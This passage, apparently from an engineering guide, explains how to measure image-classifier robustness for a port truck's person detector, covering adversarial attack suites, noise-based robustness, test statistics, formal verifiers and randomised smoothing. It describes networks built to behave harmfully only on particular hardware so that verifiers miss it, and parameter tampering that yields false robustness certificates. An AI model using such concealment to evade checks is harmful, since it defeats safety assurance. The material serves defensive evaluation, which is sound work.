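This upper limit can be very loose. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. One network, trained to cope with the worst of a batch of random perturbations, classified 41.8% of the images correctly under a 10-step search, 33.5% under 20 steps, and none under a different kind of 20-step search. Another network, trained on adversarial examples generated during training (adversarial training), scored 50.9%, 49.5% and 49.2% on the same three tests. A designer who ran only the 10-step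 search would have seen a gap of nine points between a fairly robust network and one with no robustness to attack. A score that falls steeply as the search gets stronger is a sign that it would fall further under an even stronger search.

One common cause is gradient masking, where the gradient gives the search little useful guidance although adversarial examples are close by. Some defences mask gradients by accident and look strong until someone attacks them in another way. Testers therefore use standard suites that combine several kinds of search. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes the most widely used suite, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two follow the gradient with different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and one changes square patches at random and needs no gradient. When AutoAttack's developers re-evaluated more than 50 defended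 networks, accuracy under attack was lower than originally published in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The suite has no settings to tune, so a team can't weaken it, on purpose or by mistake, for a network it prefers.

Passing a standard suite of attacks does not prove that a network is robust. Talluri cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack with an older one. Both may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, and both were allowed 10,000 iterations per image. On CIFAR-10 networks, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases where the older one failed. The older attack succeeded in 263 cases where the new one failed, so a tester who used only the new attack would have counted them as robust.

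The choice of attack should also reflect what an attacker could do at the port. An attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the network to change every pixel slightly, but could use a sticker or a torch to change a small part of the scene a great deal. A network that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. Talluri summarises a benchmark of 16 networks under nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging type, the networks did worse than random guessing, even where their average performance across the attacks had improved.

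Full attack suites are slow, so a team with many candidate networks may want to screen the candidates first. One screening score measures how well a network separates the classes internally, and it is about 30 times faster to compute than a gradient search. Talluri reports a Kendall rank correlation of at least 0.81 between this score and AutoAttack. At 0.81, the two methods rank about one pair of networks in ten in opposite orders. The score's developers validated it on only one family of architectures. The score can help a team drop the weakest candidates but not choose between two good ones.

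### What the public leaderboards show

RobustBench is the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. It fixes the images, the permitted distance and the attack suite, so its results are comparable. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench's four tracks. Three tracks limit the largest change to any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The fourth limits the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

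| Images | Permitted distance | Leader: accuracy without attack | Leader: accuracy under AutoAttack | Average of all networks under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in L2 distance | 95.5% | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (0.031) per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 46.7% |

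The best ImageNet network on the leaderboard gets more than a third of the images wrong when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 1.6% of the brightness range. The leaderboard's newest entry is from 2024, so its results may understate what is possible now.

Robustness to attack also usually reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found average losses of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the track. On ImageNet, the average loss was 8.5 points, though one of the 30 robust networks was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. A person detector that lost 8.5 points in clear weather would probably fail its clear-weather limit. The designer should therefore establish that an attack of this kind is a credible hazard before giving up so much accuracy to resist it.

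Engineers can use a leaderboard to find architectures and training methods to try. Its scores do not predict a network's robustness on the truck, because they were measured on different images and a different task, with a perturbation much smaller than fog.

### The probability of surviving random noise

Sensor noise is neither graded like fog nor chosen by an opponent. For noise, the designer needs to know how often it causes an error. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the network stays correct when a perturbation comes at random from a stated distribution D:

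PR(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), where δ comes from D and ‖δ‖ ≤ γ.

Here f is the network, x the image and y its correct label. To estimate the probability, the tester runs the network on, say, 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and counts the correct answers. This method needs no gradients, so it also works when a supplier gives access only to the network's outputs.

Random noise and adversarial search can give opposite results for the same network. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a network with ordinary training kept 97.6% of its correct answers under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, but none under AutoAttack, an adversarial search. Adversarial examples existed near every image, but random noise rarely produced them. A high score under noise is therefore good evidence that a network can handle a noisy sensor, but it doesn't show whether the network can resist an attacker.

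The scores also need care because they often count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of noise, but it leaves out the network's ordinary errors. Multiplying the scores by accuracy on clean images (94.9% for ordinary training and 83.8% for adversarial training) gives the share of all images that each network gets right under noise, apart from any errors that the noise happens to correct:

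| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training: correct answers kept | Adversarial training: correct answers kept | Ordinary training: all images right | Adversarial training: all images right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97.6% | 99.6% | 93% | 84% |
| 0.08 | 76.2% | 97.9% | 72% | 82% |
| 0.12 | 47.1% | 94.9% | 45% | 80% |

The adversarially trained network keeps a larger share of its correct answers at every noise level. But the ordinary network is right more often when the noise is weak, because it makes far fewer errors without noise. The better choice depends on how noisy the camera is, which the team can measure.

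Measured robustness also depends on the noise distribution. Researchers usually assume uniform or Gaussian noise because these are easy to generate, but real camera noise may be stronger in dark parts of an image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead trained a small network to produce the noise distribution that causes the most errors within a permitted distance of 16/255, or about 0.06, per pixel. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network kept 97.2% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 76.3% under the fitted noise and none under AutoAttack. The larger ResNet-50 kept 94.9% under uniform noise and 86.8% under the fitted noise, so the choice of distribution changed which network looked more robust.

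The fitted figure is meant as a cautious estimate for when the true distribution is unknown, but it is not a guaranteed minimum. In theory, noise that can adapt to each image is at least as harmful as noise that can't. Yet in one set of experiments by Wang and colleagues, 84.2% of the network's correct answers stayed correct under adaptive noise, compared with 73.3% under non-adaptive noise. The fitting procedure must have missed more harmful adaptive distributions, much as an adversarial search can miss adversarial examples. For the port truck, it would be better to record the camera's noise in darkness, heat and vibration, and to use fitted noise to check how much a wrong assumption could matter.

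### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim define a single figure that includes ordinary errors. Tower robustness is the probability that the network is right about a randomly chosen image after a random perturbation within a given distance:

TR = P( f(x′) = y ), where x′ is a random point within distance ε of a random image x.

Tower robustness is named after the tower law of probability. Under this law, the overall probability that an image survives a perturbation equals the average of the probabilities for each image. If half the images survive every perturbation and each of the others survives 80% of them, tower robustness is 90%. Adversarial robustness would be only 50%, because it counts an image as a failure if even one perturbation is harmful.

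Their procedure first tests each image separately. The tester chooses a tolerable error share κ and a significance level α, adds random noise to the image n times, and counts the errors k. If the true error share were exactly κ, the probability of seeing k errors or fewer would be

p-value = Σ C(n, i) × κⁱ × (1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

The image passes if this probability is at most α, because so few errors would then be unlikely if the true share were κ or more. In an example from the paper, the network makes 2 errors in 30 trials and κ is 0.01. The p-value is 0.997, so the image does not pass. If there are no errors, the formula simplifies to (1 − κ)ⁿ. The image then passes after 22 trials when κ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, and after 299 when κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05.

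If s is the share of images that pass, tower robustness is greater than

(1 − κ) × (s − α) / (1 + α).

The formula subtracts α because some bad images will pass by luck, and multiplies by 1 − κ because an image that passes may still have an error share of κ. Mu and Lim applied it to six training methods, using 10,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the highest lower bound was just over 90.6%, and adversarial training came second with slightly more than 80%. Stricter settings of κ and α raise the bound. With both at the default of 0.1, even a perfect network's bound could not exceed 74%, so the 90.6% must come from stricter settings.

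The method that trains on the worst of a batch of random perturbations performed best. In *PRBench*, the network trained with this same method got every image wrong under one of the attacks. The two results are compatible because tower robustness measures resistance to random noise, but a supplier who quoted only the 90.6% would give a very misleading impression of security.

If a designer wants only the overall figure, a simpler test gives a tighter lower bound. The tester draws 10,000 independent images, perturbs each one once, and counts the correct answers. If 9,800 are right, the exact binomial method gives a lower bound of about 97.7% with 95% confidence. The two-stage procedure with κ = α = 0.01 could not give a bound above 97.0%, even for a perfect network. Testing each image many times is still worthwhile when the designer wants to know which images are fragile, for instance those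 of people in dark clothing.

### A bound on the error under Gaussian noise

Some networks output a number instead of a class, such as the distance to a person. For these, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure based on the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the true values. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the inputs, compute the error over the whole test set, and repeat this many times. The measure is the smallest limit θ that the error stays within at least 95% of the time:

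ρ(σ) = the smallest θ such that P( MSE with noise σ ≤ θ ) ≥ 0.95.

A smaller value means a more robust network. For networks that output a class, they use a similar squared error on the predicted probabilities. They then divide ρ by the error without noise and plot the result against σ. This version of a robustness curve rises as the noise increases because it shows error instead of accuracy.

The experiments used one small network on each of five data sets, with σ measured relative to the normal spread of each input. When noise affected every numeric input, the error on MNIST doubled at σ = 0.15 and the error on breast cancer diagnoses at 0.30. The error on heart disease diagnoses had not quite doubled at σ = 1. On the two smallest data sets, which had only 31 entries each, the error doubled at 0.05 for predicting cancer deaths and at 0.07 for predicting flu vaccination rates.

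Levene and Harris also fit an S-shaped curve to each plot and compute an index from its shape. The index ranks the network for cancer deaths as the most robust of the five, even though its error doubles at the lowest noise level. This is because the index depends only on how early and how steeply the curve rises towards its own maximum, not on the curve's height. Instead of the index, a designer should use the noise level at which the error exceeds the permitted limit.

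Dividing by the original error can also mislead when comparing candidates. If noise raises one network's error from 0.01 to 0.03 and another's from 0.04 to 0.06, the first error triples and the second grows by half, but the first network still has the lower error both with and without noise. The undivided value of ρ avoids this problem. But the 95% refers to the error over the whole test set, so, as with most averages, a few images could fail under almost every noise sample without raising that error much.

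### How many tests are enough

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability equals 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

No failures in n tests therefore put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Every failure raises the number:

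| Failures observed | Tests needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Tests needed for a limit of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 31,000 |

The right-hand column applies to the braking aid for aircraft, where each test would be a complete taxi operation past a sign. The team has to choose the number of tests in advance, because the confidence is lower than 95% if it keeps testing until the bound drops below the limit.

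The same binomial method also reduces the number of images needed for the braking aid's limit on single images, from the 26,393 required by Hoeffding's inequality to about 7,500 at the same tolerance and confidence. It needs fewer because it takes into account that misses are fairly rare.

Both calculations assume independent tests. Adding noise 1,000 times to each of 30 photographs produces 30,000 images but only 30 scenes. Testing on these images can show that the network handles noise in those scenes, but it provides almost no evidence about other scenes. As with successive video frames, only separate encounters count as independent tests, so demonstrating a low failure rate can require recording many operations. If fog occurs in 2% of operations, a team would have to record about 750,000 operations to encounter 15,000 foggy ones.

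### Weighting results by conditions of use

Teams therefore test rare conditions more often than they occur. They correct for this afterwards by weighting, as in the earlier comparison of two networks in fog, with w as each condition's share of use and p as its failure rate:

P(failure) = Σ w(c) × p(c), summed over all conditions.

Suppose the port has clear weather 90% of the time, rain 8% and fog 2%. The team runs 3,000 independent tests in each condition and sees 30 failures, all in fog. Pooling the tests gives a failure rate of 30 in 9,000, or about 33 in 10,000. This is too high, because fog makes up a third of the tests but only 2% of actual use. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs gives 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000.

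This estimate is less certain than it looks. To be 95% confident in all three bounds at once, the team can compute each at 98.3% confidence. The upper bounds are then about 14 failures in 10,000 for clear weather and rain and 146 in 10,000 for fog, and their weighted sum is 16 in 10,000. Most of that sum comes from clear weather, even though the network never failed there, because clear weather accounts for 90% of use and 3,000 tests are too few to give a tighter bound. With 30,000 clear-weather tests and still no failures, the sum would fall to about 5 in 10,000. The team therefore needs many tests in clear weather to bound the overall rate, as well as many in fog to check the fog limit.

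Published reliability models for learned components follow the same principle at a finer scale. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2023), Dong, Huang and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, they estimate the probability that an input in real use falls into it and the share of inputs there that the network gets wrong. Summing the products of these two estimates over all cells gives the probability of an error on a random input in use. The network's robustness within each cell therefore contributes to the reliability figure. Estimating how use is spread over the cells is hard because camera images have so many dimensions that almost every cell is empty in any data set. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* also weights results by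 the pattern of use, but reports a range of reliability instead of a single value to reflect uncertain assumptions.

For a port truck, a few dozen named conditions are more practical than cells, and an assessor can check their weights against weather records. Wang and colleagues likewise define a network's overall robustness as its average over the data distribution. In practice, that average is calculated on a test set, so it applies to the port only if the test set has the port's mix of weather, light and people.

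Weighting does not work for attackers. They choose when to act, so the team cannot multiply the failure rate under attack by a frequency taken from past records. The requirement for attacks has to stand on its own, next to the weighted rate for everything that happens by chance. The following table matches each measure to the hazards it informs:

| Measure | Weather | Sensor noise | Deliberate attacker |
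|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at each strength of a corruption | Yes, once real recordings confirm the filters | Yes, if the filter matches the sensor | No |
| Adversarial search with a standard suite | No, because fog changes pixels by far more than the permitted distance | Only that harmful noise exists, not how often it occurs | Yes, but a failed search does not rule out an attack |
| Probabilistic or tower robustness | Only if the distribution describes the weather | Yes, for the stated distribution | No |
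| Probabilistic robustness under fitted noise | No | Yes, when the true distribution is unknown | Only one who tries random noise |
| Error bound under Gaussian noise | No | Yes, for the average error over a test set | No |
| Failure bound from independent tests | Yes, for the weather in the recordings | Yes, for the noise in the recordings | No |
| Failure rate weighted by conditions of use | Yes, if the weights match the site | Yes, if the weights match the site | No, because the attacker chooses the conditions |

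## Measuring robustness by proof

An adversarial search that fails leaves open whether an adversarial example exists. A verifier is a program that tries to settle the question by proof. Given one test input x and a distance ε, it tries to prove that no input within that distance changes the network's decision:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input within the distance that changes the decision), or no answer. Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which the verifier finds a proof. Because a wrong decision can be stable too, teams often count only the inputs that the network also classifies correctly, and call this share certified accuracy.

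### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest proofs use interval bounds. The verifier replaces each input value with the range of values it can take, then works out the range of every later quantity in the network. Take a tiny network with two sensor readings as inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and one hidden unit:

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

ReLU, a very common step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The decision margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the other classes. In this network it equals 2h − 1, and the decision stays the same as long as the margin is positive. For the original readings, h is 1, so the margin is also 1.

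| Quantity | Range at distance 0.1 | Range at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| h | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Margin, 2h − 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

At distance 0.1, the margin is at least 0.6, which proves that the decision stays the same for all of the infinitely many inputs within that distance. At distance 0.3, the range includes negative values, so the method can't prove that the decision stays the same. At distance ε, the lowest margin is 2(1 − 2ε) − 1, or 1 − 4ε, which is positive when ε is below 0.25. For this network, 0.25 is also the true robustness radius. At distance 0.3, for example, the readings (0.7, 0.3) give a margin of −0.2 and change the decision.

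In most networks, interval bounds stop proving the decision well before the true radius. Suppose the network has a second hidden unit that computes the same value as the first, and the margin is 3h₁ − h₂ − 1. Because h₁ and h₂ are always equal, the network behaves as before. But interval arithmetic treats the units as unrelated and combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which never occur together. At distance 0.2, both units range from 0.6 to 1.4, so the lower bound is 3 × 0.6 − 1.4 − 1 = −0.6, although the true minimum is 0.2. Interval bounds now prove the decision only up to a distance of 0.125, half the true radius.

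### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Linear bound propagation reduces this slack by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs instead of two constants. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6 within distance 0.2, so both units output x₁ − x₂. The margin is then 2(x₁ − x₂) − 1, which is at least 0.2, so the proof succeeds.

Some slack remains for units whose input can be either negative or positive. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the tightest straight line above ReLU rises from 0 to 1. At an input of 0, this line allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it is positive. ReLU is linear in each case. If a case still has no proof, the verifier splits it again at another unit. Thirty such units can produce more than a billion cases,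 but tight bounds settle many of them together.

The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines the two methods. Its developers describe it in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The program uses gradient ascent to make the linear bounds as tight as possible, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a general optimisation solver.

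A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks if it has unlimited time, but a time limit makes it incomplete in practice. More time also brings diminishing returns. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) stopped alpha-beta-CROWN after five minutes per image because it had solved few competition tasks beyond that point.

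Incomplete methods can be much faster. One uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at the test input exceeds L × ε, the decision cannot change. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that this check takes milliseconds per input. The check works best on networks trained to have a small L, because in other networks a single constant for the whole network overestimates how fast the margin can fall.

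### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, where each tool runs on rented machines of equal cost and has a time limit for every task. Each task is to prove or refute one property of one network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that alpha-beta-CROWN won with 2,575 solved tasks in the main track. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%). The two totals are not comparable because the main track grew from 16 groups of tasks to 24.

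"Solved" includes counterexamples as well as proofs, so the share of solved tasks does not measure how robust the networks are. These are some of alpha-beta-CROWN's results in 2026:

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
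| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Almost a third of the tasks in the main track came from one group of small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these tasks. Without them, the share of tasks it solved falls to 91%.

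The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier solved every task for the network with 138 million parameters, but in some of those tasks only a single pixel could change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 tasks remained undecided, partly because a transformer's arithmetic is harder to bound than ReLU. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN, who proposed these tasks, had also removed images that a simpler method could already verify. For the moving camera, the permitted movements, such as 0.01 millimetres of travel or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, were far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a port truck.

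Verifiers can also contain bugs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, but that result is hard to trust because almost none of the images had known adversarial examples, which meant false proofs would rarely be caught. On other tasks, the organisers penalised ACT ten times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. They penalised NeuralSAT 94 times and alpha-beta-CROWN once.

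A team can reduce this risk by running two verifiers on the same tasks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks without a penalty. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck and alpha-beta-CROWN share some techniques, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle networks that are too large for these verifiers, because it needs only the network's outputs. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. This majority vote is the smoothed network. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, credit the best-known guarantee for classifiers to Cohen and colleagues, who published it in 2019. If the network chooses the winning class with probability at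 least p under the noise, and p is above one half, the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Moving the input by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. In the worst case, this reduces the winning class's share of the copies from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

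For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a radius of 1.16 covers a change of 0.003 in all of them at once, or a change from 0 to 1 in any single value. Fog that lightens every value by 0.2 moves the image a distance of about 78, far outside that radius.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the tester estimates it. The tester first uses a small sample of noisy copies to identify the winning class, then draws a fresh sample, counts how often that class wins, and computes a lower confidence bound on p with the binomial method. If all n copies in the fresh sample agree and the accepted failure probability is α, the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, the tester needs 688 copies that all agree to show that p is at least 0.99.

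| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 688 | 0.9900 | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Using ten times as many copies increases the radius only from 1.60 to 1.91. Certifying 10,000 test images with 10,000 copies each takes 100 million runs of the network. Each certificate also has a probability of up to 0.001 of being wrong, so on average up to ten of the 10,000 could be false.

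The guarantee applies only to the smoothed network, so the truck would have to use the smoothed network. If the truck used 100 noisy copies of each frame at 30 frames per second, the network would have to run 3,000 times a second. With only 100 copies, the result of the vote could also differ from the one the tester certified, particularly when two classes get similar numbers of votes.

Strong noise also makes the task harder, and a standard deviation of 0.5 is half the brightness range. In the *PRBench* tests, a network with standard training kept only 47% of its correct answers under much weaker noise of at most 0.12 per pixel. Smoothing therefore usually requires a network trained on noisy images, and the designer should check how well the smoothed version performs in clear weather.

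Smoothing also works for networks that output a number, such as the distance to a person. The smoothed output is then the average over the noisy copies. If the outputs have a variance of at most C under the noise, Zhang and Frank prove that the average moves by less than a tolerance t within an L2 distance of

R = σ × √ln(1 + t²/C).

With σ = 0.5, a tolerance of 2 metres and a variance of 1 square metre, the radius is about 0.63. Also estimating how steeply the average changes near the input gives larger radii. The paper criticises some earlier methods for guaranteeing that the smoothed output stays close to the original network's output, although the system in use would rely on the smoothed output.

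### Comparing certified scores

A certified score is a lower bound on the share of test inputs at which the network is robust. A low score can mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier ran out of time. For example, the Relusplitter program, used in some of the competition's tasks, rewrites a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify, so two networks with identical behaviour can get different scores.

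Undecided cases can leave a ranking open. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks of different widths on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a permitted change of 2/255 per pixel and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

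The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider one could be more robust if most of its undecided images turned out to be safe. Two other pairs of networks also had overlapping ranges. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 tasks timed out, after using about 35 days of computing in total. A designer comparing networks should use the same verifier, distance and time limit for each, and ask for the share of undecided images along with the proofs.

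The training method matters too, because some methods keep the bounds tight, which makes proofs easier. The six networks above were trained this way, and the verifier certified 60% to 66% of the CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 2/255, or about 0.008. Le and Cao trained ten small networks in the ordinary way on handwritten digits, a much easier task. These networks were about 99.5% accurate, but their average certified share at a distance of 0.008 was only 22%. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different architectures and time limits and may have scaled the pixels differently.

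Some of the higher score may therefore reflect easier proofs, and raising the score can also lower accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks in the table were 84% and 85% accurate, compared with 95% for the ordinarily trained network in *PRBench*.

The chosen distance also affects the scores. In Le and Cao's digit experiment, the average certified share fell from 82% at a distance of 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. The certified share also varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed. A supplier who reports a score at only one distance could make a network look strong or weak by changing that distance slightly. It is safer to ask for scores at several distances, including the one in the requirement.

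Each proof covers only inputs close to one test input. Ten thousand proofs for daylight pictures do not cover a picture taken at dusk, so the certified share is an estimate from a sample, like any other test result. A fast check could in principle run on every new frame in the truck, but it would prove only that small changes to the frame would not change the decision, not that the decision is correct.

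### Rounding errors

Most verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations, and different processors add numbers in different orders. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs more digits than the format can hold, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in the 2025 competition that changed the network's decision on one machine but not on another. In 2026, the organisers specified a reference environment and re-ran every counterexample there.

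A proof about the exact network therefore may not hold for the network on the truck. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and switch to harmful behaviour on a particular type of machine. Every verifier they tested missed this behaviour.

False certificates appear to pose little danger in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray searched for them in three image classifiers and found them only at L2 distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory and power, the distances rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. In 32-bit arithmetic, the search found no false certificate for any test image at the distances normally used to evaluate these networks (0.14 to 0.3).

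The result changed when Murray altered the networks' parameters. Adding a very large constant in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next leaves the certificates unchanged but greatly magnifies the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was still 98.3% accurate, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false at the usual distance. For CIFAR-10, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. A designer who downloads a network from a public registry cannot rule out such tampering by checking its accuracy or certified score.

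Murray's certifier calculates a separate limit on the rounding errors and adds it to the margin that a proof requires. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. The method so far covers only fairly simple, fully connected networks.

Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the examples and wrong on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. These figures do not apply to specialised tools such as alpha-beta-CROWN, but they show that checking a whole network's code is not yet practical.

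### Where proof is practical now

Proof works best for small networks that read a few sensor values. The collision avoidance networks have 300 hidden units and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Three verifiers settled all 186 tasks, with a limit of about two minutes each. In 47 cases, the result was a counterexample, which gives the designer an exact situation to examine.

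When a network has only a few inputs, a proof can cover a whole operating region instead of just the area around individual test points. In one group of competition tasks, the verifier must determine whether a control system satisfies a safety property over its entire bounded range of states, where each state is described by two to six numbers. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 12 tasks, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. On the port truck, a small network that turns speed, load and distance into a braking command would be a good candidate for such a proof.

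The truck's person detector is too large to verify this way. The competition includes an object detector, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 66 of the detector's 72 tasks, but the images measured only 52 × 52 pixels and the developers had replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network. Another group of tasks had 1.2 million input values, compared with about 6 million in a single frame from a high-definition camera, and all six results were counterexamples rather than proofs.

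Even a proof for the full detector would usually cover only small, independent changes to pixels. To prove robustness to a disturbance such as haze, researchers can describe it with a few numbers and have the verifier vary those instead. In the competition, a second network generated slanted versions of handwritten digits, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 72 tasks, 64 of them with proofs. Such a proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so the team still needs real recordings to check that those images resemble the camera's.

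## Comparing candidate networks

Once a team has measured several candidates in the same way, it has to work out what the differences mean for its own system. Three studies from 2018, 2020 and 2021 used robustness measurements to choose among networks. The networks classified handwritten digits and small pictures of objects and traffic signs, so their rankings are of little use now, but a designer can still use the studies' methods and learn from their mistakes.

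### Counting pixels in seven digit networks

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* measures change by the L0 distance, the number of pixels that differ between two images. So an image's robustness radius is a number of pixels, each of which may change by any amount. A network's global robustness is the average radius over the test images.

Finding the exact radius would mean trying every combination of pixels, and the 784 pixels in an MNIST image form about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples. The study's tool instead calculates lower and upper limits on the radius. It first changes each pixel separately, trying several brightness values. If no single change alters the decision, the radius is at least 1. The tool then ranks the pixels by how far each can lower the network's confidence, changes the most damaging ones together until the decision changes,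 and undoes any unnecessary changes. The number of changes left is an upper limit. Repeating this with pairs and triples brings the limits closer together. For one small network, the estimated average radius was 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 at the end.

The researchers applied this method to seven MNIST networks, using 1,000 test images. The networks had different layers but identical training settings, and all classified every training image correctly. DNN-1 and DNN-3 were more robust than DNN-6 and DNN-7 but had lower test accuracy. The study concludes that test accuracy is "not a good proxy for robustness" and names DNN-4 as a good balance of the two.

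DNN-7, the deepest network, was among the less robust. DNN-6 had one more convolutional layer than DNN-5 and was much less robust. DNN-3 was more robust than DNN-2, and the researchers attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers.

These lessons are weaker than the warning about accuracy. They come from comparisons of individual networks, and Le and Cao found that the random seed alone can change robustness considerably. Larger studies also suggest the opposite. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 networks on ImageNet and found that robustness to attack tended to increase with both parameter count and accuracy. But such a trend is little help in choosing among five shortlisted networks with nearly equal accuracy, so the designer still has to measure the robustness of each one.

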